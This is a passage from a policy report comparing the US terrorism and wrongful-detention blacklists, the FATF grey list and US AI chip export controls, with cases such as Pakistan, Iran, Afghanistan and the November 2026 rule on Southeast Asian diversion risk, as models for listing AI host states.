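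*Deadly Connections* (2005), by the political scientist Daniel Byman, distinguishes active sponsors from passive ones, governments that knowingly let a group raise money, recruit or find sanctuary without helping it themselves. The distinction bears directly on hosting. Pakistan's official policy after 1993 was supposed to end active support, while Washington kept complaining about passive support. An all-or-nothing list handles passive sponsors badly, since the full set of penalties looks excessive and the alternative is to do nothing.

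Meghan O'Sullivan, a political scientist who later served on the National Security Council, studied sanctions on Iran, Iraq, Libya and Sudan in *Shrewd Sanctions* (2003). She argued that governments should match sanctions to a specific goal, because measures that can contain a country may be poorly suited to changing its behaviour. A terrorism listing brings the same core penalties whatever the Secretary of State hopes to achieve.

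Sanctions in general have a discouraging record. In a 1990 study that Peed cites, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott judged that 34 percent of the sanctions they examined had at least partly achieved their goal. For those begun between 1973 and 1990, the share was 24 percent. Sanctions that sought a major change in the target's policies without armed intervention succeeded in three of thirty cases. The study covered many kinds of sanctions by many countries, so its figures are only a rough guide to how well the list works.

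There seems to be no published statistical study that isolates the effect of the state list, and one would be hard to do. Only eight countries have ever been on it, most were under other sanctions at the same time, and no comparable group of governments was left alone. Pillar thought that nobody could measure the effect accurately. Researchers have more data on the much longer American list of terrorist groups. *Can Blacklisting Reduce Terrorist Attacks?* (2020) develops a theory of when listing a group works, but a group that loses donors is in a very different position from a government that loses export licences.

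### The case for discretion

If the law had required Christopher to list every government that met the criteria, he might have had to list Pakistan in 1993. Eight years later, President George W. Bush needed Pakistani airspace and supply routes for the war in Afghanistan. If Pakistan had still been listed, Bush could have waived the aid ban, but he would have had to justify arms sales one at a time. To end the designation, he would have had to certify that Pakistan had supported no terrorism for six months, even though it had been the Taliban's main backer. The Russian case raises a similar concern about peace talks. A strict rule would also have tempted officials to deny the evidence, since that would have been the only way to protect a partner.

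Washington can use its discretion over listings to spare its partners, and governments that see this have good reason to regard the state sponsors list as a list of American enemies. Pakistan stayed off it even after American forces found and killed bin Laden in a Pakistani garrison town in 2011, although Washington never publicly showed that the country's leaders had known he was there.

Reformers have tried to give officials less discretion over the facts while leaving them discretion over the penalties. The National Commission on Terrorism proposed using the "not cooperating fully" list as a warning to governments moving towards designation and an intermediate step for those leaving it. It named Pakistan as a candidate, along with Greece, where terrorists had attacked American people or interests 146 times and the authorities had solved one case. Secretaries of State have since put Venezuela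 on that list but never Pakistan, so the lighter penalty did not overcome their reluctance to name a partner. Michael Sheehan, the Clinton official who also favoured removal in stages, wanted the President to be able to choose from a menu of sanctions. He also objected to members of Congress who wanted Cuba on the state sponsors list because of its human rights record, and said he had told them to "get your own sanctions, don't use mine".

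Peed proposed that independent fact finders advise the Secretary, who would still decide. His model was the federal Commission on International Religious Freedom, which recommends countries for a State Department blacklist of governments that violate religious freedom. In 2003 the commission urged the Secretary to name Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkmenistan, and he named none of them. Peed took this as proof of how political such lists are. But in 2004 the Secretary did designate Saudi Arabia, and the department later waived the sanctions. Years of public recommendations may have helped bring this about, and the waiver made it easier to name an ally.

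### Politics and effectiveness

There is strong evidence that the list is political. Iraq's removal in 1982 and the White House's explanation on Russia are enough to show that officials weigh interests that are not in the statutes. Critics often argue that the list is therefore useless, but that is a separate claim about what happens after the Secretary lists a government.

The list can do real economic damage even when officials apply it inconsistently, and an accurate listing can fail to change a government's conduct. Sudan's listing kept foreign banks away even though it was badly out of date. Iran's is the best founded, yet Iran went on arming militias for four decades. The threat to list Pakistan produced some change within weeks, although alliance politics may have decided whether Secretary of State Warren Christopher carried it out.

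Political use can still weaken the list over time, because a close partner may conclude that Washington will never list it. Pakistan's leaders had reason to think so after 1993. The State Department had told them it would "not hesitate" to list Pakistan if official support for terrorism resumed, but it never listed the country.

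## Two other blacklists: wrongful detention and money laundering

Michael Sheehan, who told members of Congress to get their own sanctions, wanted the President to be able to choose penalties from a menu. In 2025 the United States created a list that works this way, for state sponsors of wrongful detention. These are governments that imprison Americans unjustly, often to bargain with Washington. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, keeps an older and very different list. The FATF held Pakistan to a detailed set of reforms for more than four years, although no Secretary of State has ever listed Pakistan as a sponsor of terrorism.

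### The order of September 2025

President Trump created the detention list on 5 September 2025 by Executive Order 14348, the White House's *Strengthening Efforts to Protect U.S. Nationals from Wrongful Detention Abroad*. The Secretary of State may designate a country if its government engages in or supports the wrongful detention of an American. Any one of these grounds is enough:

- A wrongful detention has taken place in the country.
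- The government has failed to release the detainee after the United States notified it that the detention was wrongful.
- The government's conduct as a whole shows that it is responsible for, complicit in or materially supporting a wrongful detention, or that it has a pattern of unjustly detaining citizens of other countries in cases that matter to the United States.

A single detention can therefore put a country on the list, whereas the terrorism list requires repeated support for terrorist acts. The trigger is also more exact, because it concerns a named person in a known country. But the Secretary decides both whether a detention is wrongful and whether to list the country. For the first decision, he applies the Levinson Act of 2020, which lists 11 factors to consider, including evidence that the detainee is innocent and signs that the detaining government wants concessions.

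After a designation, the Secretary reviews his existing powers and uses those he considers appropriate. He can impose economic sanctions, bar people from entering the United States, restrict aid and exports, and forbid Americans to use their passports to travel to the country. None of these penalties takes effect automatically, so a government could in theory be listed without facing any of them.

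The name "state sponsor of wrongful detention" deliberately echoes the terrorism list, but the penalties come from several sources. A senior official said the penalties would resemble those for Foreign Terrorist Organizations, and that a government would get notice and some time to act before sanctions began (Psaledakis and Holland, 2025, *Trump signs executive order paving way for state sponsor of wrongful detention*). CBS News' *Trump administration labels Iran a state sponsor of wrongful detention* described the powers as partly modelled on terrorism designations but legally distinct from them.

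Under the order, the Secretary may end a designation if the government has released the Americans, changed its leadership or its policy on such detentions, and given credible assurances. The President may also direct him to end it without certifying anything about the country's conduct, so a President could trade removal for something unrelated, as Trump did with Sudan's opening to Israel.

The order also covers any entity that controls most or all of a country's territory, whether or not Washington recognises it as the government. This closes the gap that kept Taliban-ruled Afghanistan off the terrorism list.

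### What Congress changed

The list became part of statute law on 18 December 2025, when Trump signed the Countering Wrongful Detention Act, which Congress had passed as part of a larger defence law. The text, now in the U.S. Code's *Designation of a foreign country as a State Sponsor*, gives a notified government 30 days to release a detainee before its refusal becomes a ground for listing. It drops the ground about citizens of other countries and adds one based on the danger that a "state or nonstate actor" in the country poses to Americans abroad. The Secretary must still find that the country has supported or taken part in a wrongful detention, but he can then list it because of the threat from a private group on its territory, which comes close to a rule about hosting.

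The act's conditions for removal are looser than the order's. The Secretary must certify to Congress that the government has released the detained Americans, helped to free hostages, changed its leadership or policies, or given assurances. As worded, assurances alone would be enough, even from a government that still held prisoners. The act does not mention removal at the President's discretion, and it is unclear whether he keeps that power over countries designated under both the order and the act.

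Under an earlier House version, a designation would have expired unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, according to Rep. Hill's office's *Countering Wrongful Detention Act of 2025 One Pager*. The enacted section has no such clause. The terrorism statutes, by contrast, require Congress to act if it wants to stop a removal. The House version would have prevented stale listings, but it would also have let either chamber end a listing by not acting.

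The act leaves several stronger penalties for later. It directs the Secretary to consider a terrorism designation as a possible response, and to assess whether to let creditors seize listed states' assets despite sovereign immunity. It also required him to brief Congress within 60 days on whether to list Afghanistan, Iran, China, Russia, Venezuela and Belarus.

### Iran and Afghanistan

Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated Iran a state sponsor of wrongful detention on 27 February 2026. In his statement, published in Iran Watch's *Iran Designated as a State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention* (2026), he threatened to ban travel to Iran on American passports and said that releasing the detained Americans could end the designation. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so nobody can tell what the designation would have achieved by itself.

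Iran already faced most of the other penalties that the designation allows. The main new threat was the passport ban, which would fall heavily on Iranian Americans with family in Iran. Hansler (2026) reports in *Trump administration designates Iran as a state sponsor of wrongful detention* that Ryan Fayhee, a lawyer working on the case of Reza Valizadeh, an Iranian-American journalist imprisoned since 2024, called the designation helpful but did not think it would free his client.

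The US designated Afghanistan next, on 9 March. Rubio demanded the release of Dennis Coyle, an American academic whom the Taliban had held since January 2025, and Mahmood Habibi, an Afghan-American businessman who disappeared in 2022. The Taliban freed Coyle on 24 March.

American officials gave the list some of the credit for Coyle's release. They said that the United States had traded nothing for him, according to Hansler (2026), *US citizen imprisoned in Afghanistan is freed after more than a year*. One official said that the Taliban had asked about the possible consequences of the designation and then seemed to decide that releasing him would help. The Taliban instead said that Coyle's mother had asked for a pardon for the Eid holiday and that Afghanistan's Supreme Court had found he had served long enough, according to AsiaOne's *Afghan Taliban releases American detainee Coyle after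 US censure*. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar had also mediated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghanistan releases American national Dennis Coyle after more than a year* (2026).

Both sides had reason to shape the story, but the timing and the Taliban's enquiry suggest that the designation helped. Such releases probably didn't require it, since the Taliban had freed three other Americans, including Ryan Corbett, early in 2025, before the list existed. According to CBS News' *Trump administration designates Afghanistan as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*, the Taliban seized Coyle six days after releasing Corbett, so a single release is weak evidence that a government has stopped wrongfully detaining people.

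Rubio kept Afghanistan on the list because other Americans were still missing. This avoided North Korea's outcome, in which Washington gave up the designation before it got what it wanted. But it also leaves the Taliban unsure how to get off the list. Pajhwok Afghan News' *Afghanistan hold no prisoner named Mahmoud Shah Habibi* (2026) reported that their spokesman repeated in August that they do not hold Habibi. They cannot release him if that is true, and they would have to admit to lying if it is not. Afghanistan was still listed in early October, according to Radio Azadi, the Afghan service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

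### Two scholars in China

Officials had named China as a target, alongside Iran and Afghanistan, when Trump signed the order. Rubio has instead made findings on individual prisoners, determining that China is wrongfully holding two Americans: Youlin Chen, a seismologist arrested in November 2024, and Min Zin, a scholar of Myanmar arrested in June 2026. The State Department made its finding about Min Zin on 20 August, according to VOA's *President Trump says he raised wrongfully detained Americans with Xi*. China accuses both men of espionage.

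These findings meet the first ground in both the order and the act, which is a wrongful detention in the country. The State Department has also called on China directly to release the men, but Rubio does not appear to have designated China, or any third country, by November 2026.

Trump pressed President Xi Jinping about Chen in Beijing in May and about both men in Washington in September, and an aide raised the cases again at a summit in Shenzhen in November, according to Head Topics' *Trump says aide raised detention of two Americans with China*, which relays Reuters. China rejects the American findings. The problem may be much larger than two cases. The Dui Hua Foundation, which negotiates with Beijing over prisoners, estimates that China is subjecting more than 200 Americans to detention, investigation or a ban on leaving the country, according to Scripps News' *‘He is not a spy’*, though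 many of these may be ordinary criminal cases or commercial disputes.

Private talks can be the better way to free a prisoner, and most of the Americans who have come home since January 2025 came from countries that Rubio never listed. But letting the secretary of state choose the penalties was supposed to make it easier to name a country that Washington did not want to punish severely. Rubio could have listed China and imposed almost no penalties. His reluctance suggests that the label itself does diplomatic damage, whatever penalties come with it.

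### How the FATF lists countries

The G7 governments founded the FATF in 1989. It has 40 members, including the United States, China and India, and regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries. It has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone, block a payment or seize an asset. Its listing process has five steps:

1. **Standards.** The FATF publishes 40 recommendations. For example, governments should make terrorist financing a crime, and banks should identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.
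2. **Evaluation.** Experts from other governments study a country's laws, visit it and write a public report. They grade its compliance with each recommendation, and grade separately how well its system works in practice on 11 outcomes.
3. **Review.** Poor grades lead to a review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, one threshold was a failing grade, "partially compliant" or worse, on 20 of the 40 recommendations. A member can also nominate a country because of a specific risk. A country that fails its evaluation normally gets a year to improve.
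4. **Listing.** If it does not improve enough, the members agree an action plan with its government and put the country on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The plan sets out what the country must do and by when.
5. **Exit.** The country reports on its progress, usually three times a year. When it has largely completed the plan, a team visits to check, and the members then decide whether to remove it.

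The black list is for countries with more serious failings. In 2025 it contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to require extra checks on dealings with all three, and to take stronger countermeasures against North Korea and Iran.

Pakistan's case shows how grey-listing can reach a government that the terrorism list missed. The United States and several European allies pushed to grey-list Pakistan in early 2018, and China, Pakistan's closest partner, dropped its initial objection. The FATF listed Pakistan that June and gave it a 27-item plan, with many items on the financing of militant groups. It later added a second plan with seven more items. In February 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of terrorist financing. Saeed founded Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022 after an on-site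 visit.

The US threat to list Pakistan in 1993 had produced vague promises about Kashmir. Under the FATF's plans, Pakistan had to prosecute people and seize assets, and outsiders checked its work. But the plans measured action against illicit finance and did not assess whether Pakistan's intelligence service had stopped helping militants, so a country could complete a good plan without ending the conduct that worried its neighbours. India still accuses Pakistan of helping militants.

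### Banks as enforcers

The FATF asks banks to take a country's grey-listing into account when they assess risk, but not to apply extra checks to customers from that country. Banks often go further, as they did in avoiding Cuba's diplomatic mission, because the accounts earn little and a mistake can bring a large fine. A grey-listing is also a public warning, and a bank would struggle to explain why it ignored it.

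Some of the pressure is also legal. The European Union normally adds countries on the FATF's lists to its own list of high-risk countries, and European banks must then make extra checks. The FATF's advice thus becomes binding law in a large market without any FATF member formally sanctioning the country.

Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls this process market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she used survival analysis to compare how quickly listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime. Listed countries did so significantly faster, and international banks moved resources away from them. She argues that the pressure works best when the assessor is credible and the country competes for foreign capital.

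She measures whether a country has passed a law, which is easy to observe and closely matches what the FATF asked for, but passing a law is a weaker measure of whether terrorists find it harder to raise money. Countries are also not listed at random, so some may have been about to change their laws anyway, although that would not explain why bankers say they consult the lists.

The most widely cited estimate of the economic cost comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for.

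| Type of inflow | Estimated fall after grey-listing, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| All capital inflows | 7.6% |
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0% |
| Portfolio investment, such as shares and bonds | 2.9% |
| Other investment, such as bank loans | 3.6% |

The last three figures do not add up to the first because Kida and Paetzold estimated each one separately. The 7.6 percent estimate calls for caution because a fall of that size is as large as the losses some countries suffer in a financial crisis. Investors may have been leaving countries with weak institutions for reasons the data do not capture, in which case the grey list caused less of the fall than estimated.

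Other studies find smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments but sent no fewer, and it found little evidence of an effect on trade. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no average effect of listing on international bank flows. These findings are easier to reconcile if the damage depends on the country. A poor country with a few foreign banking connections can lose most of them, while an offshore centre may keep its customers or even attract people who like weak rules.

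The United Arab Emirates, which is building some of the world's largest AI data centres, was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. According to UN figures, its inward foreign direct investment rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to about $31 billion in 2023. High oil prices and an influx of Russian money and businesses may have hidden some damage, but the listing did not scare investors away. The UAE still created new enforcement bodies and increased its fines to get off the list. Its government evidently cared about its reputation as a financial centre, so a listing may influence a rich host even when it does little economic harm.

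### Who ends up on the grey list

In June 2025 the grey list had 24 jurisdictions, 12 of them in Africa. Critics say that poor states suffer most of the harm, because they lack the trained police, prosecutors and bank supervisors needed to meet the standards and depend more on a few foreign banks. Much of the world's dirty money passes through London, New York and other rich financial centres. When banks withdraw, migrants may pay more to send money home, and charities may struggle to pay their staff. Some governments have also used the FATF's standards as an excuse to restrict charities that criticise them.

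The FATF accepted part of this criticism in October 2024. It now gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors of more than $10 billion. It will normally review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and it can give them two years to improve instead of one. It expected the change to halve the number of these countries that enter the process. Similar priorities make sense for an AI list, since a country without large computing facilities has little capacity to host frontier AI.

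### The three lists compared

| | Terrorism list | Wrongful detention list | FATF lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US Secretary of State | The US Secretary of State | Member governments, by consensus |
| How exact the trigger is | Vague: "repeatedly provided support" | Fairly exact: one detention that the Secretary has found wrongful | Mostly exact: grades against published standards, though members can also nominate a country |
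| Are consequences automatic? | Mostly | No | Banks decide for themselves; EU law adds checks |
| How a state gets off | The President certifies conduct and assurances to Congress | The Secretary certifies one of four conditions; the order also lets the President decide | It completes an action plan, and a visiting team checks |
| Are powerful states listed? | No major power | Neither China nor Russia so far | Russia from 2000 to 2002; Turkey and South Africa more recently; never the United States or China |

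The FATF can offer a clear exit because its trigger is exact. Evaluators record which standards a country fails, so the members can write a plan that lists the repairs, and the government knows what will satisfy them. Sudan never had such a plan for leaving the terrorism list, and it faced new conditions for years after it had stopped supporting terrorism. The FATF's method is also expensive and slow. An evaluation takes more than a year, and a country can wait several years between evaluations, which would be a serious weakness for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

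Consensus spreads responsibility, so a government finds it harder to dismiss a listing as American hostility. Turkey and South Africa were FATF members when the FATF listed them, and both completed their plans. But a few members can protect a friendly government. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have not agreed to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist it. Russia was on an earlier version of the list from 2000 to 2002, before it became a member, and came off after passing new laws.

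The FATF has never listed the United States, but it has publicly graded the country. Its evaluators reported in 2016 that Americans could easily set up companies without revealing who owned them, and gave the United States the lowest grade on four of the 40 recommendations. The country's other grades kept it off the list. In January 2021 Congress required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury, partly in response to years of such criticism, and the FATF raised the grade on company ownership in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

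## Country lists in AI policy

Banks apply most of the pressure on countries the FATF lists. In AI, the United States can apply pressure itself, because American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips that train and run frontier AI. American export law applies to those chips abroad, even when a foreign factory makes them. Since January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, has used this authority to sort countries.

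### Three tiers in January 2025

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule put every country in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea | No licence needed if the buyer certified that it met security standards |
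| 2 | About 120 others, including Portugal, Austria, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates | Up to a national cap, or through companies that BIS had approved |
| 3 | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau | Effectively none |

According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule reflected the risk of misuse and of diversion, which means passing chips on to a buyer who could not have obtained them legally. In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security built Tier 3 almost entirely from an existing list, filled Tier 1 with close partners, and put everyone else in Tier 2. Countries such as Portugal could therefore be restricted without any official finding against them.

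The Diffusion Rule restricted countries by default and exempted only 18 foreign governments. Under the terrorism list, by contrast, a country faces no penalties until a Secretary of State makes a finding against it. Restricting countries by default spares officials from accusing anyone in public, but it also leaves a restricted government with no accusation to respond to.

Tier 2 countries could still buy many chips. The Biden White House capped each country at about 50,000 advanced chips and offered to double the cap for governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with Washington's. The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out the limits under which large companies could exceed the cap. A company based in a Tier 1 country could place at most 25 percent of its AI compute outside Tier 1, and at most 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country.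 American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates, but would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

These limits dealt directly with hosting. Supporters of the rule feared that Gulf states with cheap energy and ample capital would attract the facilities that train frontier AI, and that China would then gain access through intermediaries or theft. BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it. But the rule protected American technology from rivals and did not address whether the technology was dangerous in its developers' hands. A Tier 1 country could let developers train any system they liked without losing its access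 to chips.

### The objections

Allies objected to their rank under the AI Diffusion Rule. Portugal, a NATO member, and Austria, an EU member, were in Tier 2, while their neighbours Spain and Germany were in Tier 1. When the Trump administration withdrew the rule, BIS cited the damage to relations with partners it had given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The objection was strong because the ranking was not based on anything these governments had done.

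Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle warned that the rule would make American companies lose foreign customers without slowing rivals much. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, said it "threatens to squander America's hard-won technological advantage". Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, and according to Mondaq, some AI companies supported the rule.

BIS might also have struggled to enforce a rule that covered every country. Its average licence processing time had risen to 38 days by 2023, while its staff had barely grown. The rule would have required about the same number of staff to check many more transactions.

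Researchers at the American think tanks RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed keeping the tiers but changing how countries moved between them. The United States Studies Centre reports that they wanted a larger top tier and a transparent way for countries to move up, by showing that they complied with export rules, adopted technical safeguards and shared American strategic interests. Outsiders can check compliance and safeguards, as the FATF's evaluators do, but judging shared strategic interests would have made the decision political again.

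### Withdrawal and the opening to China

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officers not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule was not formally rescinded until 19 November 2026. For those 18 months the tiers remained in the regulations but were not enforced, and companies were unsure which parts of the older guidance written into them still applied.

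Meanwhile, the administration changed China's access to chips several times without changing its category. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, and in July it said it would approve them. In January 2026 a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved exports of certain more powerful chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

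Under that rule, as published in the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers to keep out prohibited users, and production for China could not take factory capacity from American orders. None of these conditions depended on anything the Chinese government did. China remained an arms-embargoed country throughout, so a chip seller could learn little from that category about what it could ship.

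### Five countries at risk of diversion

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up in China. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries. The A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) client alert and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describe how BIS will review applications:

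| Destination | Review |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Presumption of denial, except case-by-case review of certain lower-performance chips for China and Macau |
| The five diversion-risk countries | Case by case |
| Countries in two older control groups, and the United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval |

The older country groups date from earlier concerns about national security and missile technology, and Saudi Arabia is in the missile group. An application to ship chips to Malaysia therefore faces a stricter formal test than one for Saudi Arabia. The United Arab Emirates gained its position through a separate July 2026 rule titled "Enhanced Favorable Treatment". Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE was one of the hosts that most worried Washington. It now also has an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight's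 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

Reusing old country groups can also unintentionally harm friendly countries. Under the new rule, chip designers based outside certain country groups cannot count as "authorized", which makes it harder to have their chips manufactured. Israel is outside those groups, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

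The Secretary of Commerce must consult either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser before adding another country to the five. The ground for adding a country is a risk on its territory, so its government need not have done anything wrong or known of any wrongdoing. The government's conduct matters later, when BIS considers a licence, because BIS looks at how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, as well as at the effect on American security. BIS may therefore approve more licences for a country that polices smuggling better, while the country stays on the list. The licensing criteria are broad, and National Law Review's account of them gives no threshold that a government could aim for.

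The licence requirement does not apply to buyers with a US headquarters or parent company, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. An American company can keep building data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for each shipment. The exemption makes sense if the worry is smuggling to China. A list aimed at dangerous AI work could not include it, because American companies develop much of the frontier AI that the list would cover.

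### "Tolerating" evasion

BIS has warned governments that it will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion of the controls, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on those countries, or lower their export control status. The foreign persons involved may face entity listings and temporary export bans.

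This warning is the closest that American AI policy has come to judging a host state by its conduct. The same verb appears in the sanctuary wording that lapsed in 2018, which applied only to governments that knew of the terrorists on their territory. Knowledge would matter for AI host states too, because a government can know that a data centre exists without knowing who rents its chips. The penalties are optional, as they are for the wrongful detention list. The warning covers only the evasion of American export controls, so a government that obeyed them but allowed reckless AI development would not be penalised under it.

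### Judging the customer instead of the host

The other main part of the November rule applies everywhere. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad, many in Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That is roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

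Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked sites. The rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. A data centre that already provided this much computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days from 19 November or face export restrictions. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt.

BIS relies on private companies to find out who is renting computing power, much as the FATF relies on banks. An exporter must obtain records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply them, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping, and BIS may presume that the exporter knew of a violation.

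This design avoids judging the host country. It applies the same customer test to a data centre in Norway as to one in Thailand, so BIS can act against either without offending its government. However, the rule's legal basis is less secure than that of country lists. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously said its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have explicitly given it the power to regulate remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court rejects the rule, Washington may have to rely more heavily on country lists.

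The administration was divided over how to proceed. Commerce said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, but that Commerce had not. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have restricted one company, while the rule restricted most buyers in five countries. The government chose the broader measure partly because its agencies disagreed about the narrower one.

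### How the five reacted

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the day after the announcement that his government could help the US check how companies there used their chips. The evidence for diversion is less simple than it appears from Nvidia's sales figures. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reported that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but that only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destination without entering the country. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply with the new restrictions, and they will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

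These responses came within days, and Pakistan reacted within weeks when Washington threatened to list it. Hosts that want American chips have a strong reason to cooperate. But Singapore was already cooperating before the listing. It began investigating companies over server purchases in February 2025 and took part in an American inspection of Megaspeed that June. It is not yet clear whether the promised checks will reduce diversion.

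Uncertainty may account for most of the cost to the hosts. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects delays of months for new projects. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Investors had put some Malaysian deals on hold before the rule appeared. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, although the five countries bear most of its direct cost.

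### Bills in Congress

Senators from both parties introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 30 April 2026. The bill would limit the President's freedom to sell chips to rivals. It lists five countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add any other country that was in the arms-embargo group on 1 January 2026 by publishing a notice.

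BIS would have to cancel existing chip licences for these countries and refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, it would have to send each proposed licence to two committees 30 days in advance and certify, among other things, that the buyer had never supported the country's military, intelligence or surveillance work and would not do so.

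Congress would choose the main targets, and the definition gives the executive no way to remove them. If one of these governments fell, as Assad's did in Syria, its successor would stay listed until Congress changed the law. The Secretary could add countries, and the definition doesn't specify what conduct would justify doing so, but only embargoed states are eligible. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates therefore could not be added, whatever they allowed on their territory.

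On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop new AI data centres in the United States until the country had strong safeguards. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without safeguards that "guarantee AI is safe and effective" and protect workers and the environment, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

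Of the American measures, this one comes closest to testing whether an AI host state is safe. It would apply the same test, based on a country's laws, to allies and rivals. Its sponsors also hold the United States to much the same standard, since Ocasio-Cortez blamed existing harms on the lack of federal AI legislation.

It would be hard to decide which countries pass. The sponsors did not say in their announcement who would judge foreign safeguards, or by what procedure. No country can "guarantee" that AI is safe, so a strict reading would extend the ban to the whole world. If the test were read loosely, a government could pass it with a statute it never enforces. The FATF guards against this by also checking how well the laws work, but its evaluations are slow. The combined test also has the same weakness as Sudan's long list of conditions. A country with excellent AI safety rules but poor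 labour protection would lose its chips, and so would have less reason to adopt the safety rules.

Judging countries by their laws might still lead them to pass laws, as listing by the Financial Action Task Force seems to have done. A country that depends on American chips would also feel more direct pressure than one that worries banks will be reluctant to do business with it.

On 3 September Sanders announced a second bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence. He described superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. Under the bill, Washington would also have to seek other governments' cooperation in keeping anyone, anywhere, from building it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It would therefore rely mainly on diplomacy abroad, whereas the moratorium bill relies on export bans.

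### Treaty proposals and the states outside them

Export controls work only while other countries need American chips. Two proposals from 2025 therefore deal with states that a chip ban might not stop.

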